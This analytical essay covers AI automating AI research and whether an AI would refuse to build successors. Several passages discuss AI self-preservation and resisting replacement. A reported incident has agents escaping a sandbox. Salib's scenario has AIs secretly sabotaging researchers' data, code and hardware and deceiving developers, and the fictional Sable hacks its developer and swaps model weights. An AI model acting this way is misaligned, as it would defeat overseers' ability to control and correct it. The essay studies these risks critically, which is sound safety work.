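Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. This measure counts lines, so a trivial line counts as much as an important one.

Claude does best when a person has already set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should expect real training runs to speed up by the same factor.

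Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both samples are typical, researchers would have to choose badly more than two-thirds of the time for Mythos Preview to win most comparisons overall.

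In September, Anthropic proposed a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research and development tasks on a scale that the research group Epoch AI devised. Raj describes the levels that matter most in *AI is now building AI*.

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI has no part in the work |
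| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI works with no person in the loop |

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and it led or collaborated in more than 90%. It did not reach AL5 in any area the company measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

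Anthropic rated its AI R&D work from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that an AI may be a poor judge of AI-generated work. The word "leads" can be misleading because a person still supplies the prompt. Claude could lead 26% of the tasks and still have very little influence on what its successor will be like.

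OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the cases. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

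### Faster work and faster progress

The capability claim concerns how fast AI improves, and faster coding doesn't translate directly into faster improvement. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast.

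The large and small figures could both be right. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to writing code, and the rest to waiting for experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 8 times as fast, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, with human review becoming a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. OpenAI names computing power as another limit, which may become more important as others disappear.

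The staff estimates are also weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and because METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't settle how much difference Mythos Preview made.

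*Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much real research AI has automated. It proposes also tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

Even on the cautious figures, AI is helping to make better AI. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, which are about 180 times as long. Over the same period AI went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. Neither company credits any of this to a theory of self-trust. The Löbian obstacle has not yet prevented AI from contributing to more capable successors.

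### Reviews and safety cases

The people who approve new models at the laboratories rely on tests and judgement instead of proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them, but this doesn't guarantee that their judgement is good.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages in developing and releasing a model. Researchers first train and test the model in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally OpenAI makes it available to outsiders. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

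During the research stage, the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring to prevent harm because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, the model's disposition to act as people intend. As the model gains access to more of the world, the company has to rely more on alignment, so the later approvals depend more on a property that the company finds hard to establish.

Other laboratories have had similar arrangements. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes review councils at Google DeepMind and a policy at Anthropic that called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.

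Engineers call such a document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For an AI in training, the argument might be that the AI could not reach the internet even if it tried, and the evidence might be records of attempts to break out of the sandbox.

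A safety case can use any kind of evidence, so it can cover things that no one can formalise. But the reviewer has to consider what the author left out, a drawback Yudkowsky also noticed in probabilistic arguments. If the model being reviewed helped write the case, the reviewer also has to consider whether the model left something out on purpose.

OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September 2026. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and leave out deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the recommendations:

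- Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model that learns to please them may stop revealing its intentions there.
- Developers should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- A monitoring system should alert a person and pause a training run before a misaligned action leads to harm.

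In the same guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability. Fallenstein saw much the same difficulty in testing.

The companies' standards are about acceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which counts self-improvement among the capabilities that could lead to severe harm, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. These phrases don't specify a figure, such as a risk of 1 in 2,000 per rewrite, and they fall well short of a guarantee. OpenAI doesn't claim to offer one, and wrote in *Research acceleration* that it did not yet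 know how to get safely all the way to recursive self-improvement by aligned systems.

### Approvals that people withheld

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI discovered this, it temporarily shut down the service its training relied on and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So people sometimes refuse to approve a successor, even when refusing is expensive. But the agents did their damage before anyone had to decide whether to release them, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

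Withholding approval from one model does not necessarily slow the rest of the laboratory's research. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, the model that preceded 6.1, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving computing power to other models.

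### AI that checks AI

People also share the checking with AI systems. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it merges. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent took it and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor must have blocked over 20,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two records per thousand, which implies that a person sees roughly one record in every one or two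 million through this process.

These figures cover the actions the monitors objected to, but not the harmful ones they missed. If the monitors missed a harmful decision once in 100 million decisions, about ten would still get through each month. Most would not affect the next model's goals, but a harmful decision by an agent working on training code or data could.

The evidence therefore supports both sides of the dispute over whether to expect tens or billions of rewrites. In the study of next steps, Anthropic compared nine of its models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Mythos Preview, which is few enough for people to examine one at a time, much as Christiano expected. But people can't examine a billion decisions a month, so they rely on AI systems to judge similar ones, which may have the same blind spots.

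### An experiment in automated alignment research

In 2013 Dai proposed leaving the Löbian obstacle for the first safe AI to solve. Nobody has tried that, but in April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents another open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people who have to train an AI more capable than they are.

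The experiment had a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed:

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% by proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power.

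The comparison somewhat favors the agents, which had ten times the roughly 80 hours that two people together work in an ordinary week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it deploys.

A more basic limit is that the experiment depended on known correct answers. The researchers needed them to calculate the ceiling, and scores based on them guided the agents' search. Nobody will have such answers for the goals of a system that is wiser than its supervisors. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research when progress is easy to score. A proposed solution to the Löbian obstacle would be harder to judge, because someone would have to decide whether the theorem's assumptions fit a real machine.

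AI help will also improve safety only if enough of it goes to safety work. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company considers these figures conservative, because when work served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

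### Taking people out of the process

Neither company has let an AI design, approve and release its own successor. Even the automated AI researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 is meant to work under human supervision. Someone who believes that capable AI requires solving the Löbian obstacle could therefore argue that human approvers supply the trust in successors that the models cannot, and that progress would stop without them.

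The problem with this argument is that the approvers have no special access to the truth about a new model. They run tests, read reports and compare the model with earlier ones, and AI systems already do part of that work. An AI that accepted the same kind of evidence could approve a successor too. It might approve bad ones, or spend months on research that leads nowhere, and no laboratory has yet found out how often either would happen. But Löb's theorem gives no reason to expect that it would be unable to keep building successors.

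The humans matter more for safety, because while they make the final decision, someone outside the chain of models can notice that the goals have changed and refuse the next version. Anthropic says that once models build their own successors, the rare misalignment in today's models could compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Alternatively, models could become aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed. The company adds that people may not manage to build the tools to tell which of the two is happening.

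## Whether an AI that cannot trust its successor would refuse to build one

Löb's theorem does not stop an AI that accepts test results from building successors. But an AI that cares about its goals might still refuse to build a more capable successor if it cannot tell whether the successor would share those goals, because the successor could defeat them. In that case, a safety problem would also slow progress in capability.

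Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves, and that almost all will protect their goals from modification. These tendencies conflict if an AI cannot improve itself without putting its goals at risk. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion assume that the AI would improve itself anyway, but Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it probably would not.

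Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a more capable successor would threaten the AI that built it, that the AI would probably recognise this threat before being able to remove it, and that AIs that wanted to refrain from building successors could do so together. When he writes that an AI "fears" its successor, he means only that it would act as if it did. Unlike the proof-based agent, which cannot approve an equal because it lacks a proof, Salib's AI can weigh probabilities and refuses because it judges the risk too high.

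### Why a successor would be a threat

Salib starts from the standard argument that advanced AI endangers people. A system can combine any level of ability with any goal. Whatever its goal, a capable system will find it useful to preserve itself and acquire resources. It is also hard to give a system the goals its maker intends. None of this depends on the maker being human, so an AI that builds a better AI runs the same risk.

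An AI may find it no easier than people do to build a successor that shares its goals, even if it can copy its own objective function, the formula that its developers used to reward it during training. Suppose AI₁, which makes paperclips, copies its objective function into a more capable AI₂. That formula probably rewarded AI₁ only for paperclips it made itself, since rewarding a system for what others do teaches it very little. The copy would therefore reward AI₂ only for its own paperclips, and AI₂ would compete with AI₁ for metal.

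AI₁ could avoid the competition by having both systems share one objective function, but its real goals may differ from that function. A system rewarded for certain results may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied them in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were always scarce during training, so collecting every one helped the AI open more chests. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected them all, although half were useless.

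AI₁ might similarly have come to care about bending metal into paperclips. If AI₂ learned from the same rewards to care about casting them instead, it might make more paperclips, but the result would be a disaster by AI₁'s values.

AI₁ also cannot copy the goals it has learned, because in today's systems they are spread across billions of parameters in a form nobody can read. It would first have to solve interpretability, the problem of working out what those parameters represent, which is also one of the main obstacles for people. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as it is for the AI's developers.

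This claim requires an AI that learned its goals in training, cares about them afterwards, and cannot read them. The claim doesn't fit Fallenstein's π-calculating machine well, because designers could write down that machine's goal and the machine could copy it.

A goal can be hard to instil even if, like "make paperclips", it takes far fewer words to state than human values do. "Open chests" is just as simple, but training for it produced an agent that collected keys. Simplicity probably helps more with checking, because AI₁ could tell more easily whether its successor's actions served the goal.

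### Whether the AI would notice in time

An AI would have reason to refuse only if it recognised the danger and could not align its successor. Whether it would refuse therefore depends on the order in which AI acquires the abilities to improve itself, recognise the risk and align a successor.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
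| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself until it recognises the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align before the other two | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AI to recognise the risk first, learn to improve itself next and learn to align its successors last. An AI that can do original AI research must already understand that systems have goals and that better systems find unexpected ways to pursue them, which is nearly all it needs to recognise the risk. Since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable AI with the right goals, research on alignment will probably produce unsafe improvements before safe ones. People fit this pattern,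 since most can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and none has solved alignment.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AIs are about as capable as people, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment before the AIs did.

He also thinks that the dangerous orders of learning would be good news if they were likely. He reasons that if AIs tend to learn alignment before they learn to improve themselves, alignment must be easier than it looks, so people can expect to solve it soon. This assumes that what is easy for an AI is easy for people. An AI might find alignment easier because it could experiment on thousands of copies of itself, an advantage people would not have.

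The step from recognising a risk to acting on it is weaker still. In 2024 GPT-4 could explain the argument, including how it applies to AIs that build other AIs, but was not very good at AI research. Models have since become much better at it, and laboratories use them to help build their successors. So a model can evidently describe a danger to its goals without acting to protect them, perhaps because it has no lasting goals. This is not a full test of Salib's prediction, since people still direct the work.

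Salib allows for a related exception in a shorter version of the paper for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He considers a narrow system that improves AI the way a chess program plays chess, with no awareness of its own goals. Such a system would never recognise the risk, a possibility he calls extremely dangerous.

### Whether AIs could hold back together

Each AI might prefer that none of them improve themselves, but improve itself anyway for fear that a rival would get ahead. Salib thinks AIs could avoid this arms race more easily than people can. They might show one another their code so that each could see what the others planned to do. Exact copies might infer one another's plans from their own. Few AIs would be capable of self-improvement at first, and small groups can reach agreement more easily.

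The AIs would also have to restrain people, because developers could go on building better models. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware or produce false results that lead to dead ends. The AIs would have a motive that people lack, since developers tend to stop running a model once they have a better one.

Showing code to another AI works only if that AI can understand it, as Salib acknowledges. But an AI that could read a rival's goals from its code could presumably check its successor's goals the same way, and would then have much less reason to refuse to build it. Copies of a single model avoid this difficulty, but the AIs most likely to be in an arms race are those from competing laboratories.

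The sabotage would also have to go undetected for as long as the AIs wanted the pause to last. Salib presents it as a way AIs might save people from building superintelligence. It would slow progress in capability, but only by having AIs deceive their developers and decide for them what research could succeed. One reader of the forum version doubted that this arrangement would be stable and asked what Salib thought would happen afterwards.

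### Improvements that need little trust

Several readers, including Dai, pointed out in comments that an AI can become more capable without changing the parts of itself that hold its goals. People take stimulants, meditate and practise better habits of thought without much fear of losing their values. One reader imagined being a human mind running on a computer. Such a mind could safely accept faster processors and more memory, then add a calculator or search engine, and might eventually become clever enough to prove that deeper changes were safe.

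Another reader expected an AI to find many such ways to get well above human ability, including gaining better knowledge of the world and training narrow AIs to act as its "fingers".

Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky, but thought they would probably bring smaller gains than more aggressive changes. He also doubted that speed and copying are as safe as they seem. A human mind running at enormous speed would find the physical world very slow, and might come to care about different problems. A copy of an AI whose goal is "maximise the metal that I bend" would want to do the bending itself, so it would compete with the original.

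The point about copies depends on how long they last. A reader suggested that the AI delete each copy when it finished its task, and not let copies make further copies. This would limit the time in which a copy's goals could drift or lead to a serious conflict. Some risk would remain, but an AI that feared detection or shutdown might accept it.

Salib's own paper contains a stronger reason to think copying could matter. He warns that people could run millions of human-level AIs and let them coordinate freely, so that "their combined efforts simulated superintelligence". Those AIs would not need new training, so running them together need not change their learned goals. Salib notes that large groups such as companies and governments often do things that none of their members intended. But people accept that risk because organisations can do much more than individuals, and an AI might make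 the same choice.

Another suggestion was that the AI change itself gradually, test each version and restore a backup if anything went wrong. Salib replied that a version with new goals would want to keep them, so it would not restore the old ones. The AI could avoid this problem by leaving its unmodified version in control of the backups, like the human operators in Fallenstein's repair story. This might work for small steps, as long as the old version could still detect a change and overrule the new version.

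*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly suggests that human-level AIs might begin by building "a slightly more capable successor that can still be trusted". Their problem would then be much like the one people face in aligning the first AIs, so a method that had worked for people might also work for them.

### Solving alignment for the wrong goals

The AI in Salib's argument puts off building a successor only until it can align one with its own goals, which need not be good for anyone else. A paperclip-making AI that solved the alignment problem would improve itself as far as it could and go on making paperclips. Until then, its caution gives people time to find their own solution, but it does not make the AI safer.

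The AI also doesn't need to overcome the Löbian obstacle to trust a successor, since good evidence that the successor shared its goals would be enough. So even if Salib is right that uncertainty about successors would deter AI from building them, it doesn't follow that AI must solve the Löbian obstacle to become superhuman.

An AI could also allow its goals to change. Goertzel (2024) treats "moderated goal evolution", in which a system's goals change within limits, as an alternative to goal stability. An AI that accepted such changes could approve successors that Salib's paperclip maker would reject. It would be less likely to stall, but people would be less sure where its goals would end up.

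### The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story

In Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI called Sable faces Salib's dilemma. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable first gains the use of 2,000 graphics processors, where an unmonitored copy coordinates all the others. Sable then tries to improve itself but finds that gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by making small adjustments to its parameters, would alter its goals. It is not intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand and keep its goals.

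It therefore expands instead by breaking into the systems of its developer, Galvanic, and secretly replacing the parameters of Sable-mini, a model the company is about to release, with a design of its own. After the release, copies of Sable-mini around the world quietly gather resources. Sable's refusal to retrain itself hardly slows its rise, because it gains power through copies and deception.

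Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a real AI would necessarily get stuck where Sable does. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and they consider it "entirely plausible" that Sable would then have reached superintelligence easily.

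Yudkowsky and Soares give their general view in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the same website. Today's AIs cannot redesign themselves because they understand their own parameters no better than people understand their own neurons, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to change. An AI might learn to edit its parameters, or work out how to build a more comprehensible kind of AI. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," they write, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

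Salib would answer that building a successor helps an AI only if its goal survives. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an AI that understood its own design would have much less reason to refuse. The two sides differ more over how long an AI would be able to improve itself but unable to preserve its goals.

The same page also complicates the idea that an AI has one set of goals to defend. An AI with conflicting drives would have to decide between them, and might regard some of them as flaws. Even if its developers managed to give it something like human curiosity, it might prefer to replace that with a calculation of what new information was worth. It would still resist changes it did not endorse, but it could welcome others that its developers would hate.

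Asking models what they want is a poor way to find out how they would choose. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it said it would like to remember more of its past conversations. They put little weight on this answer because models will also claim to be hungry. GPT-4's fluent account of why AIs should fear their successors deserves similar caution.

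### Readers' doubts about self-improvement

In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a post on the forum LessWrong, KvmanThinking (2025) drew a different conclusion from the dilemma. KvmanThinking argued that an AI would need great intelligence to improve itself and keep its goals, and that an AI that intelligent could already take over the world. The post's question was how an AI would reach that level in the first place.

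One commenter, Josh Snider, agreed that an AI would probably be able to take over before it could build a more powerful AI that perfectly shared its values. If so, the lack of a theory of self-trust would not protect anyone, because the AI would become dangerous before it reached that point. Snider also thought an AI's reluctance to build a successor would make little difference to how capable AI became, because once models can improve themselves, "their makers will have them do it".

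Salib had anticipated this. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), he observed that the leading laboratories were deliberately making their models better at AI research. In his paper, he warns that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past human level themselves. To prevent this, an AI would have to not only decline to help but also stop its developers from training it further or from using another model.

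Another commenter, faul_sname, argued that if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a more capable successor because it might not advance their goals, the successor will come from the one that does not care or wrongly believes its goals are safe.

If many AIs decide independently, at least one is likely to build a successor even if each is very likely to refuse. If each of 100 AIs had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would build a successor would be about 63%. With 500 AIs it would be over 99%. Copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so a laboratory that ran only copies of a cautious model might find that they all refuse. But there are many laboratories, and each has a reason to prefer a model that will build a successor.

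KvmanThinking replied that almost any AI with goals will want to keep them, because a future AI that stopped caring about a goal would do little to achieve it. An AI that doesn't care about keeping its goals should therefore be very rare. Commenters questioned whether this describes the systems that labs build. Faul_sname gave the example of an agent asked to speed up some GPU code. The agent will rearrange operations and test the result, but it is very unlikely to consider whether the code will help train a rival AI and sabotage the work if so.

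Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why anyone should be confident that AIs capable of building successors would have fixed, strongly guarded goals. Charlie Steiner thought that repeated self-modification would eventually produce systems that protect their goals, but that the process could start with something much less coherent, "like a LLM or a human".

If Steiner is right, systems that don't guard their goals could drive progress at first and later build one that does. That system might pause, as Salib expects, but it would already be more capable than its predecessors, and it would protect whatever goals it had by then. Selection for systems that don't guard their goals is therefore a reason to doubt both that AI will stall and that its original goals will survive.

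### How long a refusal could last

An AI's refusal can slow progress only if further progress requires changes that threaten its goals, and if developers or less cautious AIs do not make those changes instead. The AI must also think waiting is worthwhile.

Let v be the share of its goals that the AI expects to achieve as it is, w the share that it would achieve through a successor with the same goals, and q the chance that the successor has them. If a successor with different goals would achieve nothing that the AI wants, building it now is better than never building it when

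q × w > v, or q > v/w.

An AI that expects to achieve 30% of its goals by itself and 90% through a faithful successor should build one if the chance that it will be faithful is above one in three. If the AI expects its developers to replace it soon, so that it would achieve only 1% by itself, a chance of just over 1 in 90 is enough. Salib gives the threat of replacement as a motive for AIs to obstruct human research, but by this calculation it is also a motive for them to gamble on a successor.

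The AI could also wait and do more research on alignment. Suppose that a year's work would raise its chance of building a faithful successor from 50% to 95%, and that it would achieve nothing if its developers replaced it in the meantime. Leaving aside other drawbacks of delay, it should wait if its chance of lasting the year is above 0.50/0.95, or about 53%. An AI that is secure in its position can wait, but AI companies regularly replace their models.

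Salib thinks the pause could be very long or even indefinite if alignment is much harder than self-improvement, especially if the AI stalls at a low level of ability. Safe improvements such as faster hardware would shorten the pause by letting the AI finish its alignment research sooner, provided its experiments sped up too.

Developers may not wait for that research to finish. If they can train a replacement willing to build a successor, the refusal delays them by roughly the time the training takes. The replacement would have less reason to protect its goals through later rewrites, including any good goals its developers had given it.

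## What researchers have judged, and what follows for priorities and publication

If the Löbian obstacle prevents AI from planning, developers will notice that their systems don't work and have every reason to solve the problem, so safety researchers can leave it to them. A safety researcher who published a solution first would also help the least careful developers build capable AI. If the obstacle threatens only goal stability, AI will work without a solution. Developers will then have little reason to look for one, and publishing it will do much less to help careless developers build capable AI.

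In 2013, the people who disagreed about the obstacle therefore also disagreed about what to work on and whether to do it in public.

### Solved as a side effect

In the *Tiling Agents* thread, one commenter wrote that most of the issues MIRI was working on were "prerequisites for any sort of AI, not just friendly AI". He expected researchers to solve them as a side effect of working on more fundamental problems. The commenter was almost certainly Steinhardt, because Fallenstein called him Jacob when explaining the martingale idea he had proposed in the same exchange. He thought MIRI had separated self-modification too sharply from everything else, since nearly every learning program modifies itself all the time. But he wasn't very confident and thought it reasonable for MIRI to follow its own intuitions.

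Christiano, who apparently wrote a reply, partly agreed with him. Christiano thought it very likely that MIRI's results would turn out to be either necessary for every AI or useful for none. He still saw a point in the work, because finding an important idea long before anyone could build the tools that used it would give people more time to work out what they were getting into.

Elsewhere in the thread, in comments that another participant quoted as Paul's, Christiano treated the obstacle as part of a larger subject, how an agent can reason about its own reasoning. He thought studying that subject might be more productive than attacking the obstacle directly, although any consistent account of it would have to deal with the obstacle.

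His best guess was that people would need a good understanding of reasoning before they could build powerful agents, but he allowed that they might not. People who had never heard of proofs or probabilities might conceivably have built deep belief nets, a type of neural network, by trial and error. Even then, he thought, learning about proof and probability would help them predict what very powerful networks would do. In such a world, theoretical research could change how far people's understanding lagged behind what they could build.

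The laboratories' models can plan and help to build their successors, and no theory of self-trust was needed. So far, this is evidence for the possibility that Christiano thought less likely. If "solved" means having a framework in which an agent keeps its goals through a very long series of rewrites, Steinhardt's prediction has not come true. If it means only that AI can plan without getting stuck, the prediction has come true, but the systems that do this do not act on proofs and so never faced the obstacle.

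Developers will solve the Löbian obstacle as a side effect of building capable AI only if capable AI requires a solution. If only safe AI requires one, somebody has to look for it deliberately. In that case, expecting developers to solve the problem anyway is a poor reason to set it aside.

### Whether the problem was a sensible place to start

Jonah Sinick, the "Jonah" whom Yudkowsky addressed, and the philosopher Nick Beckstead doubted that the obstacle was relevant at all. A fellow commenter credited Beckstead with the example of the person who keeps upgrading a weather computer.

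Sinick argued that MIRI's model was one of perhaps ten billion equally plausible ones. He compared AI researchers to the engineers who designed the first bridges, who also faced a vast number of possible designs but could rule out many at once with a single discovery, such as that some material was too weak for any bridge. He expected experiments to narrow the possibilities for AI in the same way, and safety research to become much easier once people could see what the first general AI would look like. Until then, he thought it better to teach people to reason well and to help those who cared about global welfare gain positions of influence.

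Yudkowsky answered that this argument would also show that sixty years of AI research had achieved nothing, since researchers had always had countless designs to choose from. In practice, ideas carry over from one design to another. His example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build AIXI, but it let critics state their objections precisely, such as that it would seize control of its own reward channel.

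He expected problems of self-reference in general to destroy the world by making an AI's goals unstable. He did not claim this of the obstacle itself, which he valued as an example precise enough to start on. MIRI later chose its wider programme on similar grounds. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says that the search for a reliable agent architecture offers the largest number of currently tractable research questions. Having many tractable questions is a good reason to expect results, though it gives less reason to think the results will matter.

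Beckstead especially wanted MIRI to explain why solving the Löbian obstacle would help AI to benefit humanity, and why AI developers would not solve it by default. He noted that the usual reasons for expecting people to handle AI badly were about safety, while the obstacle sounded like a problem in getting AI to work at all. A member of MIRI's staff, apparently Muehlhauser, agreed that MIRI still had a lot to explain on both points.

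MIRI could answer the second question better today, because developers have not needed a solution and so have had no reason to find one. But the same evidence makes the first question harder, because the systems they built barely resemble the agents in MIRI's model. Anyone who thinks the theory matters for safety has to show how it would apply to a large neural network whose goals nobody can read.

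A participant, probably Steinhardt, took a more relaxed view than Beckstead. He had attended one of MIRI's workshops on the obstacle though he did not expect the results to be relevant. In his experience, scientific fields that were willing to entertain such research tended to be healthier overall.

### Dewey's estimate

By 2017 the dispute had become a question about funding. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design", the attempt to describe the basic parts of reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. This research includes the Löbian obstacle because it covers how an agent can reason about another agent at least as powerful as itself. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call highly reliable agent design one of the most controversial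 and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

Dewey estimated that this research, if it matured, would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He put the chance at about 10% if they did a reasonable amount.

He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He thought that if advanced AI came soon, it would probably resemble the machine learning of the time, which researchers found extremely hard to connect to such axioms. He also considered the lack of support from AI researchers important. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Some thought one paper novel and impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other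 technical work.

He lowered the figure from 20% to 10% because he found an alternative more promising, which was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such an AI could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse.

Dewey was wary of relying too much on the reviewers. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a real advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, so he knew experts could overlook good work from outside their field. He also respected MIRI's researchers and thought it would be a mistake to give their view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. Since almost nobody else was likely to fund this research, he wanted enough of it to continue that people could find out if he was wrong.

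Soares replied that he was worried about design decisions that seem small at the time and are very hard to undo. He didn't expect anyone to prove an advanced AI safe or to rid its code of bugs. One such decision dates from the early 1970s, when the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security flaws. If developers can make a similar mistake about how an AI reasons about itself, following Sinick's advice to wait until the design is clear could leave them with a mistake that is very hard to undo.

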